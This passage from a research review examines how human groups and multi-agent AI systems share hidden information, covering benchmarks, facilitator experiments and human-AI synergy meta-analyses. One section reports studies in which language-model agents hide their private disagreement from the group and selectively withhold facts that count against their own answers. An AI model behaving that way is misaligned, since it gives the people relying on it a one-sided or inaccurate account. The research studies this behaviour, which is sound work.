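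A more elaborate version checks each request before making it. It generates the messages that all the possible requests would produce, scores the resulting discussions, and replaces a request that scores too far below the best one. This comes with a statistical guarantee about the system's own score for the discussion, but not about whether the final answer is correct. Average accuracy across 12 models was about the same with this check, at 83%.

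Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested a much smaller change, an instruction to consider what the other agents might know, lack or believe before sending a message or choosing an answer. On HiddenBench, this raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B from 67.4% to 75.3%, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 71.5% to 79.2%. Each gain is equivalent to about five of the 65 tasks. The instruction also applied to the final decision, so it may have improved how agents used the facts as well as how they shared them.

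Without help, the newer models do much better here than most of the 15 that Li and colleagues tested, so the 30.1% average may be out of date. But for DeepSeek-V4-Flash without help, Ruan and colleagues measured 71.5% and Babu and colleagues measured 38.4%, even though the agents took turns in a fixed order in both repair studies. This 33-point difference is four times the gain from the added instruction. Details such as the number of rounds or the limit on message length may therefore matter more than the repair, and comparisons are reliable only within one study.

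### When members have reasons to withhold

The agents in these tests had nothing to gain from hiding a fact. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied agents that withhold disagreement rather than facts. They compared the answer each agent gave the group with its answer to a separate query that it was told nobody else would see.

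Their model describes what happens when nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability c. If it does, it comes to accept the majority's answer in private with probability a. If it speaks up, the disagreement can lead agents to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. The number of correct agents is then multiplied in each round by

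1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ, its gain from speaking up, is greater than ca, its loss from keeping quiet. This means that c must be below a critical rate:

c* = γ/(γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the critical rate is about 0.55. The few who are right can win over the rest if agents hide their disagreement less often than that, but eventually give in if agents hide it more often.

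Across nine models, discussion helped less the further the rate at which agents hid disagreement rose above the critical rate. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide disagreement less, and telling them to value cohesion made them hide it more. But when agents always had to state their private answers, accuracy clearly improved for only one of four models. Agents using the other three models were already mostly stating their private answers, so the problem was that they had accepted the majority's view.

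Models that reason at length before answering also shared facts that supported their own answer and withheld those that counted against it, much as people favour facts that fit their preferences. A facilitator should therefore ask members for evidence against their own view, since asking only what they think may bring out more one-sided evidence.

Such requests will do less for people who have something to lose, such as the committee member who recommended last year's loan. An instruction to be honest can change how a model responds, but it does not remove that member's risk. One proposal is to let members speak through the AI, which rewords a member's message and presents it to the group. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) lists this among the ways an AI can mediate a discussion. In the experiment with senior and junior members described earlier, such a relay made the juniors feel less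 safe than they did without AI. Having the AI post a message also cannot hide the source of a fact that only one person could know.

### What these results imply for people

HiddenBench, *Consilience*, the HiddenBench test in *BASIS* and the work on hidden disagreement all measured how AI agents talk to one another. Their results imply that an AI added to a human group with ordinary instructions may not ask what others know or mention its own private facts. Developers who want a model to draw people out should instruct it to do so and test whether it does.

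The results are weaker evidence that the same repairs would work on people. An agent has its facts as text and usually shares them when asked, while a person may have forgotten a fact, be unable to express it, or prefer to hide it. The version of the *Consilience* controller that checks its requests must also try each one on the agents before choosing, which nobody can do with a human committee. The simple rules avoid this step but require every member to report probabilities after each message, which would be tiresome in a meeting.

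People also have more trouble than AIs using facts once they hear them. When Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people a record of a complete exchange of information, most still missed the right candidate, whereas AI agents on HiddenBench were right more than nine times in ten when they had every fact. A method that only gets facts shared could therefore be enough for a group of AIs but not for a group of people.

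### Asking and combining in human groups

Hsu (2026) separated these two functions in an experiment for *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, a master's thesis from National Chengchi University in Taiwan. Hsu put three people and one AI in a group chat on the messaging service LINE and gave them a hidden-profile task. The AI could ask members for information, combine what they had stated, do both, or stay out of the discussion.

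| | AI does not combine facts | AI combines facts |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not ask questions | Highest accuracy and sense of autonomy | People found it helpful, but it did not bring out enough facts to improve decisions |
| AI asks questions | More private facts, but lower satisfaction and worse decisions | The combining partly made up for the burden of the questions |

The AI's questions significantly increased the number of private facts that people disclosed, which is direct evidence that an AI can draw out what only one person knows. Yet the groups whose AI did not take part made the most accurate decisions. Hsu suggests that the questions brought out more information than members could take in, and that members felt less in control of the decision.

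Hsu also found a significant positive interaction between asking and combining, meaning that the two together did better than their separate effects would predict, though not necessarily better than no intervention. For example, if asking alone lowered a score by 20 points and combining alone lowered it by 5, their separate effects would predict a loss of 25. A loss of only 10 would be a positive interaction, but the score would still be lower than without the AI. Hsu describes the AI that did both as a balance between good decisions and a good experience, not as the most accurate option.

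The thesis is a reason for caution, but it does not show that intervention generally makes groups less accurate. Its abstract ranks the conditions without giving the number of groups or how often the groups in each condition were right, so the groups without intervention could have led by a wide margin or by one small enough to be due to chance. Examiners assess a master's thesis, but it does not normally go through a journal's peer review, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment.

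Hsu discusses, as a limitation, the effect of members who preferred the right answer from the start. In the pilot-selection experiment, groups did far better when one member had initially favoured the best candidate. If the groups without intervention happened to include a few more such people, those groups could have done better even if the AI did no harm.

The result also conflicts with the hiring experiment, where more groups were correct with a facilitator that could both nudge and summarise. But that facilitator knew which private facts each person held. An AI without this knowledge has to ask more general questions, and people may spend time answering with irrelevant facts.

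### An experiment that would settle the question

The next experiment should test whether an AI can draw out private facts from people when it sees only the chat and does not know who knows what. Researchers could randomly assign groups of four people to one of four conditions:

- free discussion
- the protocol from HiddenBench on a printed sheet, with no AI
- an AI that asks questions
- an AI that asks questions and summarises the answers

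The comparison with the printed sheet is essential because, if groups using the sheet bring out as many facts as groups using the AI, the benefit comes from the structure of the discussion and groups do not need an AI to get it.

The researchers should also design the task so that members have different reasons to stay silent. One member could have a fact that matters only in combination with a colleague's, like the destination of the supply truck. Another could learn to recognise a failing machine from video clips and then have to explain in words what she noticed. A third could earn a small bonus if the group chose an option that her own fact counts against. In separate groups, a member working for the researchers could do most of the talking, to test whether the AI gets the others to speak.

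The study should mainly measure whether each planted fact appears in the chat, and record accuracy separately. Each person should also vote before and after the discussion, so that the researchers can tell whether a group failed to bring out the facts or failed to use them. The study would need about 96 groups per condition, roughly twice as many as the hiring experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct groups from 35% to 55%. If the AI did better than the printed sheet only where someone had been given no chance to speak, it would be useful for managing turns. It would also have to bring out more of the facts that matter only in combination to show that it can find knowledge whose importance the holder does not see.

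## Whether sharing more information leads to more accurate decisions

A group can hear more facts and still choose the wrong option. In Hsu's experiment, an AI's questions brought out more private facts, yet the groups made worse decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* reports a much larger experiment in which an AI facilitator got people to state more facts, but their groups were no more likely to choose the best option.

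### The host-city experiment

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people through Prolific and asked them, in groups of five, to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event like the Olympics. There were ten facts about each city, and each group member saw 14 or 15 of the 30. Some facts were advantages, such as friendly residents, some were drawbacks, such as traffic, and a few were irrelevant, such as the presence of a motor manufacturer.

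The researchers scored each city by adding a point for every advantage and subtracting one for every drawback. The table shows the scores based on the full list and on the sheets of the five members, who used colours as nicknames.

| Facts | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's sheet | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Green's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange's sheet | 2 | 3 | 2 |
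| Pink's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Red's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Eldoron has seven advantages and one drawback, while Myloria has five advantages and three drawbacks. But most of Eldoron's advantages appeared on only one sheet each, whereas some of Myloria's, such as its nightlife, appeared on all five. Everyone therefore had reason to prefer Myloria slightly at first. Green would have changed her mind after hearing a net three points in Eldoron's favour, and sharing all the facts would have given her six.

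The groups chatted for ten minutes. Seventy had no help, 71 saw a reminder beforehand that people might have different information, 70 had a sixth participant as facilitator, and 70 had GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model than the GPT-5 used in the hiring experiment. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. Both had the same instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

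| | No facilitation | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional facts stated, compared with no facilitation | – | 1.3 (not significant) | 0.4 (not significant) | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose stated facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

GPT-4o increased the number of facts stated by 2.9, or 0.61 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. Groups with GPT-4o did not send more messages, so each message contained more information on average. They also stated 1.6 more facts than groups given the reminder (p = 0.021), which suggests that GPT-4o did more than remind people to share.

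The improvement seems to have come from the least active member of each group, who contributed more when GPT-4o facilitated, while the most active member contributed about the same. GPT-4o addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who were participants without special training. Some people appreciated these prompts, but others felt singled out.

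None of this led to better choices. Sixteen of the 70 groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 22 of the 70 without facilitation. The differences among the four conditions were not significant (p = 0.42), so there is no good evidence that GPT-4o made decisions worse. But the 95% confidence interval calculated from these two counts runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 6, so a large improvement is unlikely in this task.

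Participants did not seem to notice that their groups had usually failed to choose the best city. In every condition, they rated their own performance highly and described their discussions as productive.

### Missing facts and misused facts

The last two rows of the table help separate failures to surface facts from failures to integrate them. In 28 of the 70 groups without facilitation, the stated facts did not favour Eldoron, so those groups had not surfaced enough of the right facts. In the other 42, the stated facts did favour Eldoron. Only 22 groups chose Eldoron, so at least 20 of those 42 chose against the facts they had stated. With GPT-4o, at least 28 of 44 groups did so.

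Groups therefore had serious trouble integrating the facts they shared. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that even a substantial increase in sharing was not enough to overcome the hidden profile. That is true of this experiment, but it is weaker evidence against sharing than it seems, because the additional facts hardly changed how often the stated facts favoured Eldoron, which was in 63% of groups with GPT-4o and 60% without facilitation. If every group had followed its stated facts, accuracy would have been only three percentage points higher with GPT-4o.

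The content of the facts may explain why. Ten of the 30 facts favour Eldoron over Myloria, namely Eldoron's seven advantages and Myloria's three drawbacks. Six favour Myloria over Eldoron, and the other 14 make no difference between the two. If the 2.9 additional facts had been a random sample of the 30, they would have moved the comparison by only about 0.4 points towards Eldoron:

2.9 × (10 − 6)/30 ≈ 0.4.

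Drawing out mainly private facts should help more, because those facts favour Eldoron more strongly. But GPT-4o's instructions were to encourage people to share all relevant information. Its groups covered the three cities somewhat more evenly, so they spent some of their ten minutes on Cragnio, which was never a strong candidate. Asking for evidence against the current favourite, as the HiddenBench protocol does, might have brought out fewer but more useful facts.

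Counting only stated facts can also exaggerate how badly a group integrates information, because it leaves out what members know but do not say. Suppose a group mentions four of Eldoron's advantages and three of Myloria's. One member's sheet lists two more advantages of Myloria, which nobody mentioned because everyone seemed to know them. She can therefore favour Myloria, by five advantages to four, without ignoring or discounting any fact.

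The researchers have released the full transcripts, so someone could work out which city each member's combined knowledge favoured. Córdova and colleagues did this for the hiring experiment. In 46 of their groups, all three members had enough information to see that candidate A was best, and 32 of those groups voted unanimously for A. The other 14 did not, even though every member had the facts and knew the rule for using them.

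It is also uncertain how many people would have chosen Eldoron with all the facts, since no group in the host-city experiment had the full list from the start. A separate sample of 119 people rated the facts one by one and mostly saw them as the researchers had intended, but these ratings don't show how people would combine the facts. The scoring gives an eager community of volunteers the same weight as a comfortable breeze, so a group that cared more about volunteers could reasonably prefer Myloria, and its choice would count as a mistake.

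### How strongly each city's facts predicted the choice

Alsobay and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see how the groups' choices varied with the facts they had stated. Let E, M and C be the scores of Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio, counting only stated facts. The model's estimate for the choice between Eldoron and Myloria is

log(odds of Eldoron over Myloria) = 0.395E − 0.734M + 0.054C.

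Each additional point for Eldoron multiplies the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while each additional point for Myloria roughly halves them. Cragnio's score has no clear effect. A point for Myloria shifts the log-odds almost twice as much as a point for Eldoron (0.734 versus 0.395).

If the stated facts gave Eldoron 4 points, Myloria 3 and Cragnio none, the log odds would be 1.58 − 2.20, or −0.62. The model would predict that the group chooses Myloria nearly twice as often as Eldoron, even though Eldoron had more points. If the group shared every fact, the scores would be 6, 2 and 0, and the odds would be about 2.5 to 1 in favour of Eldoron. So the model implies that more complete sharing would help, although very few groups can have come close to that.

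Myloria's score could predict the choice even if nobody gave facts about Myloria too much weight, because the facts a group states are partly a result of its preferences. If most members want Myloria, they will tend to mention its advantages and leave out its drawbacks, which raises its score. This is a realistic concern, since Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, found that people prefer to discuss and ask for information that fits their preference.

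The published equation also has no constant term to capture a general lean towards Myloria unrelated to the stated facts. If the researchers fitted the model that way, such a lean would appear as extra weight on Myloria's score, because that score was probably above zero in most groups. They warn that their estimates describe how facts and choices were correlated, not what would happen if a group heard one more fact.

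To find out whether people really misjudge facts that contradict their preference, researchers have to control which facts people receive.

### How early preferences survive new facts

In the experiments described earlier, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, had participants read the record of a complete discussion. Participants made wrong choices because they judged facts that supported their first choice to be better than facts that contradicted it, which psychologists call preference-consistent evaluation.

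This can happen without any wish to be proved right. Someone who prefers Myloria may accept without much thought that its businesses are supportive. When she hears that Eldoron is a top tourist destination, which doesn't fit her view, she examines the claim more closely and wonders whether its hotels will already be full. Close examination tends to find weaknesses, so the facts that contradict her view look worse, even though she has tried to be careful.

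The 2003 experiments left two other explanations open. One is that the other members in the record confirmed the facts they shared with the participant, and in the first experiment those facts mostly supported the wrong candidate. The other is that the conversation format may have made the facts hard to compare. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues addressed both in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010).

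In their first experiment, some participants' initial facts favoured candidate C, while the facts that other members confirmed favoured candidate B. The full record showed that A was best. Of these participants, 58% stayed with C, 23% chose A and 19% chose B, the expected choice if confirmation by others were the main influence. Among participants whose initial facts favoured B, 58% also kept their first choice. People could therefore keep a wrong preference without the group's support.

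The second experiment replaced the conversation with lists. Some people received one misleading list, chose a candidate, and then received two more lists that completed the information. Others received the same three lists at once.

| How people received the facts | Correct individual choices |
|---|---|
| One list, a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% |
| All three lists at once, with no earlier choice | 78% |
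| A single complete list | 87% |

Everyone in the table had every fact in writing when they made their final choice. The experimenters had also told them that one candidate was clearly the best and promised cinema vouchers for finding that candidate. Most people who had already made a choice still picked the wrong candidate.

Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25% figure to estimate how groups of three would do if they exchanged every fact without any of the usual problems of discussion. If a group follows its majority, it needs at least two members who see the right answer:

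3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16.

If one correct member is always able to convince the others, the group needs only one:

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58.

By this estimate, a facilitator that got every fact stated but did nothing about people's preferences would still leave between 42% and 84% of such groups with the wrong answer. The range depends on four correct choices among 16 people, so the true figures could be quite different. The estimate also assumes that members judge the facts separately, while people in a real discussion might correct one another's reasoning or reinforce one another's mistakes. In the same experiment, real groups did worse than the estimate, with only one of 15 choosing correctly.

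Discovering that they agree seems likely to reinforce people's views. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011), 120 students chose between two applicants for a job at a travel agency. They then read three more information sheets, which they believed came from the other members of their group. Together, the sheets always showed that the applicant the student had rejected was better.

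Before the students read them, the researchers told some that two of their three colleagues shared their preference. Only 22% of these students ended up choosing the right applicant, compared with 53% of those who were told nothing about their colleagues' preferences. The students who believed they had majority support also judged new facts more in favour of their first choice, which partly explained their lower accuracy. Of those who believed all three colleagues disagreed with them, 56% chose correctly, though some may simply have followed the others.

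The researchers also told half the students that one applicant was demonstrably better and the other half that the choice could not be settled objectively. Accuracy did not differ significantly, with 41% and 47% correct. However, the message was not very convincing, since the two halves differed only slightly when asked whether a correct choice existed.

These findings suggest that a facilitator should collect facts before members reveal their preferences, and perhaps show all the facts together rather than one at a time. Neither GPT-4o in the host-city experiment nor GPT-5 in the hiring experiment ran the discussion this way. This approach would keep members from learning too early that everyone else agreed, though they would still form a preference as soon as they read their own sheets.

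### Why facilitation seemed to work in the hiring experiment

The host-city result is hard to reconcile with that of Córdova and colleagues, whose AI facilitators raised the share of correct groups from 33% to 57%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If AI had the same effect on accuracy in both experiments, the measured effects would differ by the observed 32 percentage points or more only about 1% of the time. But the experiments differed in almost every respect that might matter.

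| | Host-city experiment | Hiring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Initial preferences | All members' facts favoured the same wrong city | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, including the right one |
| Decision rule | "Reasonable criteria", with no scoring rule in the quoted instructions | Choose the candidate with the most exceptional ratings |
| Payment | Flat $3.75, with no bonus described | $2.80, plus $1.50 each if the whole group was right |
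| AI model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| What the AI did | Asked for facts and kept track of pros and cons | Summarised, nudged quiet members and argued against the favourite |
| When the AI posted | Every 90 seconds and on request | When it judged that a message would help |
| Discussion time | Ten minutes | At least five minutes, with a median of 7.7 |
| Definition of a correct group | Most members reported that the group had chosen the best city | All three members voted for the best candidate |

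The definition of a correct group is the most clearly supported explanation. Most of the improvement in the hiring experiment could have come from split groups reaching agreement. The host-city groups had little room for this gain, because all members reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 groups. Members reported what the group had decided rather than how they would have voted, so private doubts did not count against the group. If AI facilitation mainly helps people agree, it would raise accuracy in the hiring experiment and leave it about the same in the host-city experiment.

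The starting preferences probably mattered too. In the hiring experiment, people could learn from the first few messages that others favoured different candidates, and one of them was usually arguing for the right candidate. In the host-city experiment, people were more likely to hear that everyone liked Myloria, similar to the condition where Rothmund and colleagues found the lowest accuracy. Earlier research on human groups also found that disagreement helps, especially when someone starts with the right answer.

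But nobody recorded which city the host-city participants preferred before they talked. Some may well have preferred Eldoron from the start, because Blue's and Orange's sheets put it only one point behind Myloria. The host-city groups without facilitation chose the best city 31% of the time, whereas the pilot-selection groups whose members had all preferred the same wrong candidate chose correctly only 7% of the time. The tasks were different, but this gap is another reason to doubt that everyone in the host-city groups began with the same preference.

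The stated rule is a plausible explanation, but neither experiment tested it. In the hiring experiment, participants had to show they understood the rule before continuing, and GPT-5's summaries counted the exceptional ratings for them. Every exceptional rating counted equally, so members had little room to argue that an unwelcome fact was unimportant. The host-city groups had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered.

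The appendices to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* suggest that the researchers may even have played down the differences between the cities. Each participant's sheet described the cities as equally capable of hosting the event, though they might differ in "non-critical ways". This was meant to focus people on the facts provided, but someone who took it literally could conclude that the facts mattered little and any city would do. In the study by Rothmund and colleagues, telling people that a better answer existed was not enough to improve their choices. That result does not rule out this explanation, because a rule for counting the facts gives people much more guidance than knowing that a better answer exists.

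The bonus alone seems less likely to explain the difference. People in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment could also win a reward for a correct choice, and this did not stop them from favoring their first preference. A bonus could still have made people pay more attention to the AI or give in more readily to a majority.

The remaining explanations are mostly guesses. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o and may have chosen better moments to intervene, but neither experiment compared models. The experiments also didn't compare groups with and without a devil's advocate, or the same messages sent at fixed and flexible times. Smaller groups may also be easier to help, since each person has more time to speak and there are fewer sheets to combine.

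Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o disrupted the discussions. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators, and participants rated it as more distracting. Some complained that it repeated itself or made them feel rushed. However, participants in the GPT-4o groups wrote as many messages as those in the other groups and found the task no more demanding. The GPT-5 facilitator could also write up to 75 words at a time, so long messages alone cannot explain why one experiment found a gain and the other did not.

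The shared version of GPT-5 also had access to each member's attributes, while GPT-4o had to get any unmentioned ones from the members. This could have helped GPT-5 get decisive facts into the discussion, but the private facilitators had the same success rate even though each had access only to its own member's attributes.

### How to separate the explanations

A new experiment could vary the likeliest causes independently and keep everything else the same. Groups of three would choose among four options, so that each member could start with a different wrong preference. The researchers would randomly assign every group to one version of each of these features:

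- **Starting facts:** all three members' facts favour the same wrong option, each member's facts favour a different wrong option, or one member's facts favour the right option and the other two members' facts favour different wrong ones.
- **Decision rule:** the instructions tell people to choose the option with the most advantages, or only to use reasonable criteria.
- **Facilitator:** the group has no AI, or it has one that asks for facts and summarises them without knowing who has which facts.

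This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the features. With 36 groups for each of the 12 combinations, the experiment would need 432 groups, or 1,296 people, fewer than Alsobay and colleagues recruited. It would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 32-point difference in the AI's effect between any two kinds of starting facts, which is the size of the gap between the existing experiments. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many groups.

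All the groups with a facilitator should have the same model, sending messages on the same schedule. The bonus should reward each person for their own correct vote, so that nobody gains by giving in. The AI should not act as a devil's advocate, at least in the first experiment, because it would be harder to tell whether any benefit came from the facts or from the challenge. A later experiment could add that role in the kinds of groups where asking and summarising had failed.

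Each person would vote privately before the discussion and again after it. The researchers would then give everyone the complete list of facts and ask for a third vote. People who switched to the right option in the third vote had probably lacked some of the facts. Missing information would not explain the votes that were still wrong. A separate set of people would see the complete list from the start, without forming an earlier preference. Comparing their votes with the third votes would show how many of the remaining errors came from the order in which people learned the facts and how many came from reasonable disagreement about their importance.

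If the AI improved private votes only in groups with a decision rule, it would probably be helping mainly by getting people to count. If it helped only where someone began with the right option, it would be helping the group make good use of an advocate it already had. If more groups became unanimous but no more private votes were correct, the AI would mainly be producing agreement. If it brought out more facts but the third vote was no more accurate than the second, drawing out still more would be unlikely to help, and researchers should work on how people weigh the facts they have.

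## How accuracy gains are measured, and against what baseline

Whether an AI appears to make a group more accurate depends on the baseline. In the host-city experiment, groups with GPT-4o as facilitator chose the best city 23% of the time. That was about 9 percentage points lower than groups without help, 7 points lower than groups with a human facilitator, and 2 points higher than groups that had only read a reminder to share what they knew. All three differences could be due to chance.

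### What each comparison isolates

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Same kind of group without AI | Whether adding the AI helped, for whatever reason |
| Group with a reminder, a printed sheet or web search | Whether the AI did more than a cheaper aid |
| Combined separate judgments | Whether discussion with the AI beat a vote or an average |
| Best member | Whether the group beat its most reliable person |
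| AI alone | Whether the people added anything to the AI |
| Full-information benchmark | How much accuracy the group still loses because its facts are spread out |

Nearly every experiment uses the first baseline. Córdova and colleagues chose it for their hiring experiment because most groups meet without a facilitator. This baseline is useful for deciding whether to add an AI to a meeting, but it cannot show which part of the AI's help mattered. In the baseball trial, for example, Scout looked up facts for some groups, while nobody did so for the others. Schumann and colleagues could have given a third set of groups a search box to test whether Scout's timing and choice of facts added anything to ordinary web search.

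A human facilitator can be a tougher baseline, depending on who facilitates. The facilitators in the host-city experiment were ordinary participants. Professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, so an AI that only matched a good one would still be useful.

To compare a group's discussion with the combined judgments of its members, researchers need each person's private answer from before the discussion. The combined judgments are a very weak baseline in hidden-profile tasks and a much stronger one in forecasting and diagnosis.

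A group's best member is hard to identify. Suppose three people each have an independent, even chance of being right. At least one of them will be right 87.5% of the time, so a researcher who picks the best member after seeing the answer key uses a baseline that no real group could have applied. A fair test would pick the member with the best record on earlier questions. The hiring and host-city groups made only one decision each, so their members had no such record.

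Researchers can easily measure the AI-alone baseline for an AI member by asking the same model the same questions, with the same facts and web access. An AI facilitator has no facts about the options, so on its own it can only guess. But researchers could give the model the finished transcript and ask it to choose. If it was right more often than the groups, the groups had stated useful facts and then misused them. Anyone could run this test on the public host-city transcripts.

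| | Host city | Hiring | Pilot selection | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheaper aid | Reminder, untrained human facilitator | No | No | No |
| Combined separate judgments | No | First choices recorded | First choices recorded | No |
| Best member, from earlier questions | No | No | No | No |
| AI alone | No | No | Follows from the design | No, but betting odds |
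| People with all the facts | No | No | In an earlier experiment | Not possible |

The pilot-selection experiment shows why the missing comparisons matter. Teams with the fully informed Alex did 40 points better than teams without AI, but 32 points worse than Alex would have done alone.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a human group working alone answers 65 correctly, including 9 of the 20 the AI got wrong. When they work together, they keep 78 of the AI's 80 correct answers and correct 4 of its 20 errors.

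| | AI right (80 questions) | AI wrong (20 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Human group alone | 56 | 9 | 65 |
| Together | 78 | 4 | 82 |

The group gained 17 points over working without AI and 2 points over the AI alone. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the benefit look much larger. The middle column also shows that the people corrected only 4 of the 9 AI errors they could have corrected. The group would have scored 89 if it had chosen the right source every time.

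In general, let a be the AI's accuracy, k the share of its correct answers that the group keeps, and c the share of its errors that the group corrects. The group's accuracy is then

ak + (1 − a)c.

Here the group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.82. The group beats the AI only if the errors it corrects, (1 − a)c, outnumber the correct answers it spoils, a(1 − k). A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. With the same k and c, this group would do worse than any AI that was right more than about 89% of the time. With an AI that was right on 95 questions, the group would score about 93.6, far above the human group's 65 but below the AI. In practice, k and c would probably change as well, since people may trust a better AI more and its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

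Groups with the same total score can also treat the AI's answers very differently. Two other groups could both score 82 with the original AI. The first keeps all 80 correct answers and corrects 2 errors, so it rarely disagrees with the AI. The second corrects 16 of the 20 errors but spoils 14 correct answers. If both groups then faced questions on which the AI was right only half the time, and corrected and spoiled its answers at the same rates as before, the first would score 55 and the second about 81.

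The questions experimenters choose determine, sometimes unintentionally, how often the AI in their study is right. Readers can apply the results to other questions only if they know both rates. The strep throat trial could measure only k because the AI's advice was always correct.

Xu and colleagues reported results separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong, and found that showing people the AI's likely answers helped mainly when the AI was right. They also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people about the parts where the AI was unsure. This method did not show the same imbalance, but it got none of the deception questions right among those where the AI was least confident.

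### What hundreds of experiments found

Synergy means that people and an AI together do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. If H, AI and HAI are the scores of the humans, the AI and the combination, synergy requires

HAI > max(H, AI).

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences between these scores as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

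People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64, a medium to large difference. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Humans more accurate than the AI | 0.46 better |
| AI more accurate than the humans | 0.54 worse |
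| Tasks that involved choosing between options | 0.27 worse |
| Tasks that involved creating something | 0.19 better (not significant) |

Two tasks used the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, a gain of 14 points but still 4 points below the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

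These results come almost entirely from people who received AI advice and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues used individuals as their unit of analysis, so the average does not show what happens when several people discuss the AI's advice. The baseline is also slightly too high when humans and AI are about equally good, because researchers use whichever scored higher in the experiment, and that score is likely to include some good luck.

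The latest update, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. It drew 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). When the researchers removed experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to 0.20. There had been some reason to expect newer systems to do better, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss was no longer clear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The update's confidence interval overlaps widely with the old one, so it is too early to say that synergy has become rarer.

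Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest cannot show whether people added anything to the AI. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have been the cause.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, including searching for papers and extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company check 30 more. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

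Most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable, which is one objection to relying on their averages. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants learned whether their answers had been right. But people judging hard-to-verify questions seldom get such feedback in time to use it, so the averages may describe their situation better than the objection suggests.

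### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters usually give a probability, so researchers need to score their confidence as well as which outcome they thought more likely. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Ming used the same measure in her forecasting pilot, but multiplied it by 100.

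Suppose a committee gives a company a 70% chance of defaulting. If it defaults, the committee scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. If 70% is the right probability given what the committee knows, it can expect to score

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If the members persuade one another to raise their forecast to 90% without learning anything new, their expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as for someone who answers 50% every time. A simple count of correct predictions would not show this, because the forecasts before and after the discussion both put the chance of default above 50%.

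Calibration is a narrower measure. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If one company in ten defaults each year, a forecaster who gives every company a 10% chance of defaulting is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish healthy companies from failing ones. Her Brier score would be 0.09, which looks excellent only because defaults are rare.

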